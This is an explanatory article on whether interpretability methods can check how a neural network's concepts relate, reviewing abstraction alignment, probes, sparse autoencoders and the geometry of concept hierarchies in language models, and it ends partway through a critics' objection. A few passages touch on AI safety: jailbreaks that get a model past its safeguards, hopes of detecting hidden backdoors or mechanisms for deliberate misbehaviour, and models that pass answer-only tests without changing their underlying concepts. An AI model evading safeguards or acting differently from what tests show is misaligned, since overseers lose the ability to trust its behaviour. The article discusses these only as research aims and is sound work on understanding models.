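# Whether interpretability can check that a model's concepts relate in ways that support generalisation

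## Why finding a model's concepts does not show how they relate

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts using examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and its developers usually cannot state them. Much interpretability work looks inside networks for concepts, meaning properties or categories that a model distinguishes, such as "animal", "plural" or "striped". Researchers can often find these concepts, but it is much less clear how to check how they relate to each other, and whether those relations help the model cope with data unlike its training data.

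### The basic terms

When an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to photos, processes a photo of a green lizard, the photo passes through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the photo's representation at that layer. This list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that the points for two sheep lie close together, while those for a sheep and a cake lie far apart.

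A concept direction is a vector in this space along which a concept's presence increases. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) gave a simple method for finding one in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get a direction for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped objects and random photos, records the model's activations for both sets at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept direction is the vector at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary between the two sets.

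A probe, such as the stripe detector, is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's representations. A probe for "animal" would take the lizard photo's activations and return yes or no. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers often read each item, called a feature, as one concept. The representation of the lizard photo might become some "scales", some "green" and some "leafy background".

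With probes and sparse autoencoders, the analyst only observes. In an intervention, the analyst changes the activations and checks what happens to the output. For example, the analyst could subtract the "animal" direction from the lizard photo's representation and see whether the label "lizard" becomes less likely. Removing or neutralising a component is called ablation, and adding a concept direction to push the output a certain way is called steering.

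Generalisation is a model's performance on inputs that were not in its training data. These inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, such as new photos of familiar species, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it in some systematic way, such as photos of species that the training set left out. This systematic difference is called a distribution shift. Often several rules fit the training data equally well and give different outputs only on out-of-distribution inputs. The rule that the model follows on those inputs is its generalisation rule.

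### One score per concept

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, argue that interpretability methods identify a model's concepts but overlook the relationships between them, and that these relationships affect the model's ability to generalise. On their view, besides confirming that a model has the concept "schnauzer", one has to check that it places schnauzers under dogs, and dogs under animals.

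Boggust and colleagues write that the usual tests examine concepts "in isolation" and measure the model's sensitivity to each one independently. One of the two works they cite is the stripes recipe. Once the analyst has the stripe direction, the analyst measures how much the score for a class such as "zebra" responds to a small move along it, then does the same for each of the other concepts. This gives one number per concept, and no step compares two concepts. The other work is Anthropic's 2024 study of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which used sparse autoencoders to produce a dictionary of features. People can compare the concepts in such results themselves, but as Boggust and colleagues point out, the comparison then happens largely inside the analyst's head, and it takes someone who knows the domain well.

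There is also a mathematical side to the problem. Many methods assume that a representation is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here each v is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and each a is the amount of that feature in the input. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a sum of feature vectors doesn't record how the features relate. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector represents a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck. A network could distinguish the two scenes by multiplying the vectors by a different matrix for each position before adding them, so that the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. But a sparse autoencoder applied to such representations would probably have two "duck" entries in its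 dictionary, one for each position, with nothing to mark them as the same concept. Whether real networks behave like this idealised case is an open question.

Some interpretability research does recover relations, so "overlook" is a bit strong for the whole field. Wattenberg and Viégas themselves describe work on the language model BERT in which researchers recovered the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree from the positions of the words' vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by some thirty researchers including Sharkey and Batson, puts the point more fairly. It observes that the arrangement of features seems to reflect meaning and function, and that sparse autoencoders and related methods leave this arrangement unexplained. It adds that treating a representation as a bag of separate features may be workable if only the relations between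 neighbouring features matter, but that the problem could be fundamental if every feature's position relative to all the others matters.

### Two classifiers with the same concepts

An invented example shows why finding a model's concepts is not enough to tell how it will generalise. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, have both learned to name animal species, and each represents a photo with two numbers. The first number is positive for reptiles and negative for birds, and the second is positive for green animals and negative for brown ones. The classifiers differ only in scale. In A, the first number is three times as large as the second, and in B the reverse is true.

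| Photo | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Brown gecko | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Green parrot | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Green tree python (not in training) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

A probe for "reptile" only needs to check whether the first number is positive, and a probe for "green" only needs to check whether the second is. Both probes score 100 per cent on both classifiers, so by the usual test the two models represent the same concepts equally well.

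Each classifier now learns the categories "reptile" and "bird" from a single photo of each, the gecko and the parrot, and gives any new photo the label of the closer example. In A, the python lies 2 units from the gecko and 6 from the parrot, so A labels it a reptile. In B, the distances are reversed, so B labels it a bird. The error comes from how B groups the animals rather than from a missing concept, since the "reptile" probe still gives the right answer for the python in both models.

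With plenty of labelled photos, B could learn to rely on its first number and the difference between A and B would shrink, so the arrangement matters most when examples are few or unrepresentative. Whether a relation supports generalisation also depends on the kind of new data. B's grouping is bad for this task, but B would do better than A at guessing which animals are hard to spot among leaves.

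Some real image models are close to classifier B. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that a standard image model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. They tested models with the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model gets three images and picks the one that does not belong. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat.

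Models that separated categories well could still arrange them very differently from the way people do. On triplets that test the boundaries between classes, ordinary supervised classifiers and models that had learned from paired images and text matched people's majority choice 82 to 94 per cent of the time. On triplets of broadly different categories, the models tested matched it only 36 to 57 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people agree with one another about 62 per cent of the time.

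Muttenthaler and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a large set of simulated human judgements. This moved the models' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. When the models had to learn each class from one labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose on every benchmark they used in which the training and test images came from different subpopulations. On a set of natural photos that models tend to get wrong, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the arrangement of a model's concepts and its generalisation can improve together. It is weaker evidence that an inspector could look at the arrangement beforehand and say where the model will fail, because nobody made such a forecast in this experiment.

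### Three kinds of relation

So far "relation" has covered several things, and they need different tests.

The first relation is "is a kind of". A schnauzer is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal. Concepts linked in this way, from specific to general, form a concept hierarchy. The relation runs one way and constrains what can occur. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives the example that a dish can contain onions or carrots only if it contains vegetables. Representing the link allows inheritance, meaning that what a model has learned about animals can apply to a species missing from its training data.

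Two concepts vary independently when either can change while the other stays the same, as with species and colour. A model that treats species and colour as independent can handle a blue frog after training on green frogs and blue birds. But *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* notes that models with human concepts built into their architecture often treat all concepts as independent, which is wrong for onions and vegetables because every onion is a vegetable. Testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If every cheerful text in the data is about holidays, a method may recover a single blend of cheerfulness and holidays, and nothing in the data would reveal this.

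The relation "is computed from" describes the steps inside the network. A classifier might compute "reptile" at a late layer from "scales" and "body shape" at earlier ones, or from "green". This relation is separate from the hierarchy of concepts. A schnauzer is a kind of dog whatever the network does, but the network may compute "animal" from fur and eyes without first computing "dog". Researchers can therefore find a sensible hierarchy in a model's representations and still be wrong about how the model reaches its answers.

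### Present, used, and true of new data

For each kind of relation, and for each method that claims to find it, there are three questions to ask:

1. Is the relation present in the model?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Does it hold on new data?

Finding concepts in a model does not show that they relate in ways that support generalisation. Classifier B's first number, for example, separates reptiles from birds without error, so the link between python and reptile can be read from it, but colour outweighs that link when B sorts the photo. Sharkey and colleagues warn more generally that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

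Wattenberg and Viégas describe one way this could happen in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In their example, a layer adds to each word's representation a transformed copy of the previous word's, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. If toxic content has the direction v, toxicity in the current word then appears as v, and toxicity in the previous word appears as Av. A probe trained on a harmless final word may detect toxicity very well through Av. But subtracting Av might do little to make the output less toxic if the next word depends mainly on v. They present the example as hypothetical, but they cite several reports of real models in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it.

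Showing that a model uses a neuron does not show which concepts the model is relating. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to become either masculine or feminine. In the toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. An analyst finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article "el", but the neuron may respond to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is biased because it computes gender from profession, whereas if it responds to men, the model is doing what it should. Both readings make the same predictions on the training data, so an analyst can't tell them apart by intervening on similar sentences, but could do so with a sentence about a woman doctor.

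Real features have failed in a similar way. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

Joshi and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions using a ladder of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they also use refusal as their example. If activations in a layer predict that a model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the conditions tested, but does not show that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). These two rungs match the first two questions, but the top rung does not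 match the third, because it concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different intervention. They treat whether a finding transfers to new conditions as a separate question, which they call transportability.

Safety assurance depends on the third question. A developer can run only a finite set of tests, and some behaviour may appear only in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding a model's mechanisms will let people predict that behaviour in advance, including hidden backdoors and ways users might get around safeguards. Their most ambitious hope, which they regard as a long way off, is to be able to state that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. A more modest version would be to identify all of a model's components, find none related to bioweapons, and conclude that the model probably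 cannot explain how to make one.

Even the modest version depends on relations more than it may appear to. A model might have no feature for a dangerous procedure and still construct the procedure by combining features for ordinary laboratory steps. Wattenberg and Viégas raise the related possibility that some ways of combining features would systematically hide important combinations from the search. Similarly, the safety of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests depends on whether its concept of a harmful request is broad enough to include new sorts of harm as kinds of harm.

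Researchers have had some success using a transformer's internals to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs, but Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods yet produces claims that are at once falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their highest rating for prediction is "maybe", which they give to probes and sparse autoencoders.

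## Comparing a model's confusions with a human concept hierarchy

Boggust and colleagues check "is a kind of" relations with a method they call abstraction alignment. It takes an existing human hierarchy, such as a classification of animals or a hospital's system of disease codes, and measures how much of a model's uncertainty stays within the hierarchy's groups. A classifier that splits its probability between apple and pear probably groups the two roughly as people do, while one that splits it between apple and motorcycle probably doesn't. The method needs only the model's outputs, not its activations.

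### From output probabilities to a score

The analyst first writes the hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a concept, and each arrow points from a concept to a more general one. The most general concept is the root. A node's level is the length of the longest path from it to the root.

Next, the analyst matches each of the model's possible answers to a node in the hierarchy. This is easy when the dataset already sorts its classes into groups. For a language model, the analyst can look up each word in WordNet, a large database that arranges English nouns from specific to general.

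The analyst then runs the model on an input, assigns the probability of each answer to its node, and adds the values up the hierarchy, so the node "flower" gets the sum of the probabilities for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. Boggust and colleagues call the result a fitted abstraction graph, and each input has its own.

Their main score, abstraction match, uses entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. For a set of values V, it is

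H(V) = −Σ v log v

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. Abstraction match is the entropy that disappears on moving from a specific level h up to a more general level g, averaged over the inputs i in a dataset D:

M(g, h) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ [H(values at level h) − H(values at level g)]

Boggust and colleagues give the example of three photos for which a classifier's probabilities split roughly 60/20/20. The table shows three such cases, using exactly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, in that order. Entropies are in nats, calculated with natural logarithms.

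| Classes | Values one level up | Entropy before | Entropy after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, oak, pine | Tree 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 0.6, aquatic mammal 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Elephant, mushroom, bus | Three groups: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The classifier is equally uncertain in all three cases if we look only at its probabilities. The hierarchy lets us distinguish a model that has identified a tree but not which kind from one that hasn't identified even the broad category.

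The second score, subgraph preference, compares two regions of the graph, a and b. It is the share of inputs on which the highest value in region a exceeds the highest value in region b:

P(a, b) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ 1[max value in a > max value in b]

Here 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An analyst could use this to check whether a model is biased towards specific job titles over general ones.

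The third score, concept co-confusion, looks for pairs of concepts that share a model's probability again and again:

C(k, l) = Σᵢ H([value of k, value of l]) / Σᵢ H([0.5, 0.5])

On a single input, values of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. A high score for two concepts in unrelated parts of the hierarchy suggests that the model treats them as similar although people do not. The published formula does not rescale the two values to sum to one, so an input that gives one concept 0.37 and the other 0 still contributes 0.53, even though the model has not confused the two.

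### An image classifier

Boggust and colleagues first tried the method on ResNet20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five, which gives a three-level graph of 121 nodes when a root is added. The classifier named the right class for 67.7 per cent of the test photos.

It did best on people and trees. For photos of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to the group level removed 74 per cent of the uncertainty. In a 2024 version of the paper, Boggust and colleagues also found that 76 per cent of the classifier's mistakes on photos of maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows disappeared if it only had to answer "tree".

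Boggust and colleagues conclude that most of the classifier's mistakes are not harmless confusions between closely related classes. Photos on which the classifier was confident in a single class, or in a single group one level up the hierarchy, made up nearly half of all photos but only 18 per cent of the mistakes. Photos on which it spread its probability across at least four separate concepts made up almost a quarter of all photos and half of the mistakes.

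The 18 per cent may make the classifier look better aligned than it is. The search checks whether the probability is concentrated, but not whether it falls on the correct group, so an elephant photo that the classifier confidently labels a mushroom would count as aligned. Abstraction match has the same gap. If the probability for an elephant photo falls entirely on maple, oak and pine, all the entropy disappears one level up. The error count from 2024 does compare the answer with the correct group, so it would make sense to report it too.

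Boggust and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on visual groupings such as colour, noting that elephants and mushrooms are both grey. This is a reasonable guess that recolouring the photos would test, but the case study examines only the pattern of confusions.

### Language models that name jobs and places

The second case study examined how specific language models' answers are. "Worker" and "painter" are both true of Claude Monet, but "painter" is more useful. The S-TEST benchmark gives a model sentences with a missing word and pairs each with one specific answer and one general answer. For a sentence about where the Lake Louise Ski Resort is, the specific answer is Alberta and the general answer is Canada. The usual score is the share of sentences for which the model gives the specific answer a higher probability than the general one.

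Boggust and colleagues widened the comparison using WordNet. Their new score compares the specific answer and everything below it with everything above it. They used the raw probability of each word here, without adding upwards. This matters because a general concept's summed value is never lower than the value of anything beneath it, so the general side would always be at least level. They tested five older models, with these results:

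| Model | Occupation, old → new | Location, old → new | Birthplace, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 70% → 79% | 49% → 96% | 61% → 99.9% |
| BERT large | 72% → 82% | 42% → 97% | 57% → 99.7% |
| RoBERTa base | 62% → 79% | 50% → 98% | 54% → 100% |
| RoBERTa large | 71% → 82% | 43% → 98% | 42% → 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 57% → 52% | 48% → 45% | 60% → 98% |

They take this as evidence that language models strongly prefer specific answers and that the old score did not show this. The results support that for the BERT and RoBERTa models, but GPT-2's preference got slightly weaker on two of the three tasks. Some of the change may come from the difference in size between the two sets, since the highest of fifty probabilities tends to be larger than the highest of five.

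The same caution applies to a harder test, which compared all the correct answers, at any level, with all the other words related to the task. The models preferred a correct answer between 0.7 and 17 per cent of the time for occupations, and between 13 and 27 per cent of the time for locations and birthplaces. Boggust and colleagues conclude that models often prefer a wrong answer to any right one. But the test compares a handful of correct words with a very large set of others, since the occupation graph alone has over 1,500 concepts on nine levels.

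Three language-model researchers also explored the results through an interactive display. In one example, the model had to name the profession of someone called Push Button. It answered "photographer" instead of the correct answer, "composer", which an ordinary benchmark would mark as wrong. The fitted graph showed that the model had put all of the probability on kinds of artist. One researcher suggested using this to improve answers. A model would give the most specific concept that passes a chosen level of confidence, which here would have been "artist".

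The display also showed that the model confused lawyers with painters, which surprised the researchers. They found its confusion of journalists with photographers natural, because many people do both jobs. The model also gave some probability to "professional" on all 4,994 occupation sentences. One researcher attributed this to phrases like "is a professional" in the training text. If that is right, the confusion comes from common phrasing and is little evidence of how the model relates jobs to each other.

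### A medical dataset

In the third case study, Boggust and colleagues used the method to audit a dataset rather than a model. They examined 3,372 notes from MIMIC-III, a set of hospital notes to which staff had assigned codes for diseases and procedures. Researchers train models on such data to assign the codes automatically. The hierarchy was ICD-9, an international classification of diseases, with 21,116 nodes on seven levels. Each node held the number of codes that a note had received at or below that node, instead of a probability.

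Four medical experts examined the results: two professional coders and two managers who oversee the use of the codes at national health organisations. They found the usual mix of codes on a single visit realistic and expected to see diabetes alongside high blood pressure. But the dataset had many codes for heart and hormonal diseases and very few for pregnancy and childbirth, so the managers worried that a model trained on notes from this large hospital would struggle in a specialist maternity clinic. The experts also disliked how often notes carried vague codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, because a model could learn to overuse them. The World Health Organization had partly addressed this problem by making the codes more specific in the next edition, ICD-10.

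Co-confusion has a different meaning in this study, where two codes score highly because patients often have both conditions, not because one has been mistaken for the other. The warning about maternity clinics concerns distribution shift, but it came from the number of codes of each kind, which an ordinary count would also show.

The two studies with experts had seven participants in total and included six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Boggust and colleagues call the work exploratory and did not compare their method with any other. The interviews therefore show that specialists can find plausible problems with this method, but not that they find more than they would with another.

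### Whether confusion reveals how a model groups concepts

The method assumes that a model tends to confuse the concepts that it groups together. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, had already tested something close to this. They trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and, for every pair of classes, compared the classes' closeness in WordNet with how often the classifiers confused them. The rank correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ordering. A crude baseline based only on whether the two classes are identical reached 0.21. The confusions therefore carry some information about the human hierarchy, but a good deal of the pattern has other causes.

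As a control, Brust and Denzler also shuffled the classes around the WordNet hierarchy and found that the shuffled version did not correlate with how similar the classes looked. Abstraction match has no such control built in and would benefit from one. When every concept has a single parent, merging options can never raise entropy, so even a meaningless grouping will remove some. The effect should be slight with CIFAR-100's 20 small groups, but it could be considerable with two or three large ones.

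A model may also be unsure because a photo is blurred or shows two objects. Boggust and colleagues argue that the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter, since either kind reflects the model's conceptual boundaries and its future behaviour. That seems right for similar photos but is less convincing for different kinds of data, because a classifier that mixes up boys and girls in 32-pixel photos might separate them well in sharp ones.

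Abstraction match also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose we doubled the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Its ranking of the answers would stay the same, but 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would become about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and the abstraction match for the three trees would fall from 0.95 to 0.60. Reporting the percentage of entropy removed, as Boggust and colleagues do for people, reduces this problem. It doesn't help when a model is confidently right, because there is almost no uncertainty to analyse. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which becomes more serious as models improve.

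### Whether outputs can stand in for the inside of a model

Boggust and colleagues describe output probabilities as a proxy for a model's internal representations. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared the two more directly, though only at the last layer, where each class has its own list of weights that works as a template for the class. They measured how similar these templates were in eight image classifiers, linked the most similar classes, and checked whether the classifiers confused the same pairs on real photos.

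They also measured the depth in WordNet of the most specific ancestor that each linked pair shared. The average was mostly between 7 and 8 for the classifiers, compared with 8 to 9 for links taken from WordNet itself. Classifiers whose linked pairs had deeper shared ancestors tended to make mistakes that matched their templates more closely. With eight classifiers in such a narrow range, this can only suggest a trend. But if the match does vary between classifiers, an analyst who sees only a model's outputs can't tell how well they reflect its templates.

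In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) found that representations across 23 language models often failed to separate opposed moral categories, or typical cases of a category from marginal ones. They also found that training on behaviour can teach a model the right answers without changing its underlying category structure, so such a model could pass a test that checks only its answers.

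Abstraction alignment therefore provides at best indirect evidence of whether a relation is present in a model. It doesn't test whether the model uses the relation, because the analyst never changes anything inside the model. Boggust and colleagues propose extracting the hierarchy from internal representations as future work.

### Whether a human hierarchy is the right standard

The classifier that split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin scores lower because CIFAR-100's hierarchy follows biology, in which sharks are fish and the other two are mammals. Yet all three are large grey sea animals, and the features that separate them, such as gills and blowholes, are barely visible in a 32-pixel photo. Boggust and colleagues suggest that developers should collect data that shows the difference if the task needs biological categories, but can redraw the hierarchy if visual similarity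 is enough.

Redrawing the hierarchy is sometimes justified. CIFAR-100 puts exactly five classes in each group, so it splits vehicles arbitrarily into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", and the classifier did badly on the second. But an analyst who keeps adjusting the hierarchy until the model fits it can no longer discover that the model is wrong. The analyst has to choose the hierarchy based on the task, ideally before anyone sees the scores. A "large sea animal" group would be adequate for counting animals from a plane, but it would lead to errors in a model that has to identify which animals breathe air.

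A hierarchy of kinds also leaves out other sorts of relation. In one of the classifiers that Filus and colleagues examined, the template for "coral reef" was close to the one for a reef fish called the rock beauty, although their most specific shared ancestor in WordNet is "object". The templates are probably close because reefs and these fish appear in the same photos. The fish photo that least resembled the reef template showed a fish out of water. Brust and Denzler found the same kind of mismatch between forests and animals that people photograph among trees. The association between the fish and the reef isn't exactly an error, since these fish live on reefs. It could still cause mistakes on new data if the classifier needs the reef to recognise the fish, and a low alignment score would not distinguish that case from a harmless one.

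A human hierarchy may not always be the right structure for a model's task. *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018) reports that adding a hierarchy to training sped up early learning on all three datasets tested, but had no other benefit on CIFAR-100 with WordNet. One possible reason it gives is that classes with related meanings often look nothing alike, so information about meaning alone can hinder learning.

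In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) analysed a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Departing from human concepts therefore does not by itself show that a model is poor, at least in a game where the rules never change.

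The evidence that human structure helps is better in ordinary vision. When Muttenthaler and colleagues moved image models towards human similarity judgements, accuracy on shifted data improved. But those judgements are graded, while a hierarchy such as CIFAR-100's records only whether a class belongs to a category. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a wolf, which counts as a dog as much as a schnauzer does under a strict species definition, although people see it as a much weaker example. They also note that doctors' categories differ with their training and experience. The vision result therefore supports matching how people judge similarity, which a published taxonomy reflects only roughly.

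### The link to generalisation

Boggust and colleagues claim that relationships between concepts affect generalisation. In the 2024 version, they support this by imagining a model that has only seen cooked crabs, learns that crabs are food, and then fails on photos of crabs at the beach. This thought experiment clearly explains how a bad hierarchy could cause a failure, but neither version of the paper measures any model on shifted data. The classifier's scores come from the standard CIFAR-100 test photos, which are in-distribution.

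The claim about trust also became narrower between the versions. In 2024, Boggust and colleagues wrote that alignment on categories such as trees may increase trust that the classifier will behave acceptably on unseen data. In 2025, they wrote only that it may increase trust that the confusion in these categories is harmless. The later claim fits the evidence better.

In a direct test, researchers could compute abstraction match for many classifiers on ordinary photos, measure the same classifiers' accuracy on shifted photos, and check whether abstraction match predicts the drop in accuracy better than ordinary test accuracy does. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although other researchers have used a related quantity, the distance in a hierarchy between wrong and right answers, to forecast accuracy on shifted data.

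The closest results since then come from work on related questions. *Similarity All The Way Up* finds that language models' representations of different languages largely recover the family tree of the Indo-European languages. Models that reflected the similarities among languages more closely also scored better on a multilingual reasoning benchmark. Abstraction alignment lacks this kind of comparison between fit to a human hierarchy and performance. However, this is a correlation across models, and more or better training data might improve both the fit and the benchmark score.

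Li and colleagues corrected how a language model represents moral categories, which made it more robust to adversarial prompts, the kind written to make a model misbehave. They used graded categories built around typical cases, which Boggust and colleagues had suggested as an improvement on strict hierarchies. Like the fine-tuning of the vision models, this experiment tested the effect of correcting a model's concepts and did not test whether the relations between them can predict how the model will generalise.

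## Reading a concept hierarchy from the geometry of a language model's representations

Abstraction alignment works from a model's outputs, so it gives only indirect evidence of how the model arranges concepts internally. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) examine that arrangement directly. They argue that in a language model the relation "is a kind of" appears as right angles between certain vectors. This claim is precise enough to test, but choosing a test that a meaningless hierarchy would fail turned out to be harder than it looks.

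### Measuring angles between words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When the model has read a text x, its last layer produces a vector λ(x). The model also stores a fixed vector γ(y), the unembedding, for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of each token depends on the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise:

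P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Park and colleagues analyse the stored token vectors. These vectors are the same for every input, so they show how the model arranges its vocabulary rather than how it processes a sentence.

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. But the angles between token vectors are partly arbitrary. If we doubled the first entry of every token vector and halved the first entry of every λ(x), all the probabilities would stay the same and the angles would change. Before anyone can say that two concepts are orthogonal, they have to choose a scale for each direction. Park and colleagues do this with a step called whitening:

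g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average token vector and Cov(γ) describes how the token vectors spread around it. Whitening centres the token vectors on zero and makes them spread equally in every direction. A matching change to λ(x) keeps the model's predictions the same.

Park and colleagues centre and rescale the vectors to approximate what they call a causal inner product. This is a way of measuring angles in which two concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, are orthogonal. Centring the vectors without rescaling them did not produce the right angles that Park and colleagues predict.

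### Concepts as vectors of definite length

Earlier work treated a concept as a direction with no particular length. Park and colleagues derive a length by setting strict requirements for what a concept vector should do. Adding the vector for "animal" to λ(x) should make animal words more likely, but it should not affect unrelated concepts, such as the language of the text, or finer distinctions, such as whether the animal is a mammal or a bird.

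Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v · (g(dog) − g(cat)). Both are animals, so this change must be zero for the "animal" vector, which means "dog" and "cat" have the same dot product with it. The same is true of every other pair of animal words. With a suitable choice of origin, all animal words then have the same dot product b with the "animal" direction, and all other words have a dot product of zero. The "animal" vector points in this direction and has length b.

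With an ideal vector of this kind, a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. Membership is all-or-nothing, as it is in strict taxonomies but not in people's judgements. In real models, Park and colleagues expect the words in a concept to scatter around b and the rest to scatter around zero, with a clear gap between the two groups.

Once concepts have lengths, we can add and subtract them. A category with several options, such as "mammal, bird, reptile or fish", becomes a polytope, a flat-faced shape with one concept vector at each corner. With three options it is normally a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron.

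### What is orthogonal to what

The vector for "animal" is not orthogonal to the vector for "mammal". It is orthogonal to the difference between them, which is what one would have to add to "animal" to get "mammal". Some invented coordinates make this easier to see:

- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- mammal = (2, 1, 0)
- bird = (2, 0, 1)

The angle between "animal" and "mammal" is about 27 degrees, but mammal − animal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have the same 2 as "animal", and each adds a component in its own new direction.

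Park and colleagues prove that four such relations hold if ideal concept vectors exist:

| Orthogonal pair | Example |
|---|---|
| A concept, and the step down to one of its kinds | animal ⊥ (mammal − animal) |
| A concept, and the contrast between two of its kinds | animal ⊥ (bird − mammal) |
| A contrast between two concepts, and a contrast within one of them | (animal − plant) ⊥ (bird − mammal) |
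| One step down the hierarchy, and the next step | (animal − organism) ⊥ (mammal − animal) |

The reasoning is the same as for the lengths. If the "animal" vector were not orthogonal to bird − mammal, adding it would change the odds of a bird against a mammal, and it would no longer represent "animal" alone.

If models do arrange concepts like this, sparse autoencoders that look for separate "mammal" and "bird" features may struggle to distinguish them. In the invented coordinates, the two vectors share a component that makes up most of their length. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for "animal" and for the differences between it and each narrower concept.

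### The test on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took concepts from WordNet and assigned each one the words at or below it in the hierarchy, so that "dog" counts for both "mammal" and "animal". They kept concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. This left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers.

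For each concept, they looked for a direction along which the concept's words have nearly the same value. They used 70 per cent of the words to find it and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the concept and 0 for others, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words fell to about 0. So most of these concepts have a direction in Gemma that also fits words not used to find it.

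They then measured the cosine of the angle between each parent concept's direction and the step from the parent to its child. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. The cosines were close to 0, as predicted, and the results for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B were similar.

Park and colleagues also describe an intervention that adds a vector pointing from "plant" towards "animal". It changed the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The smaller average has a standard deviation of 1.2, and for many individual pairs of words the odds shifted by a factor of three or more. These changes can be calculated without running the model on any text, because each is always the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors. The intervention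 is therefore another way of measuring the same angles, and it can't show that the model uses them when it processes a sentence.

### The objection that made-up hierarchies look the same

After the paper's first version came out in 2024, critics ran its code on categories that should not have had this structure. They tried emotion words, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and five categories made of unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model. They got similar pictures each time, with apparent right angles between concepts and neat polytopes.

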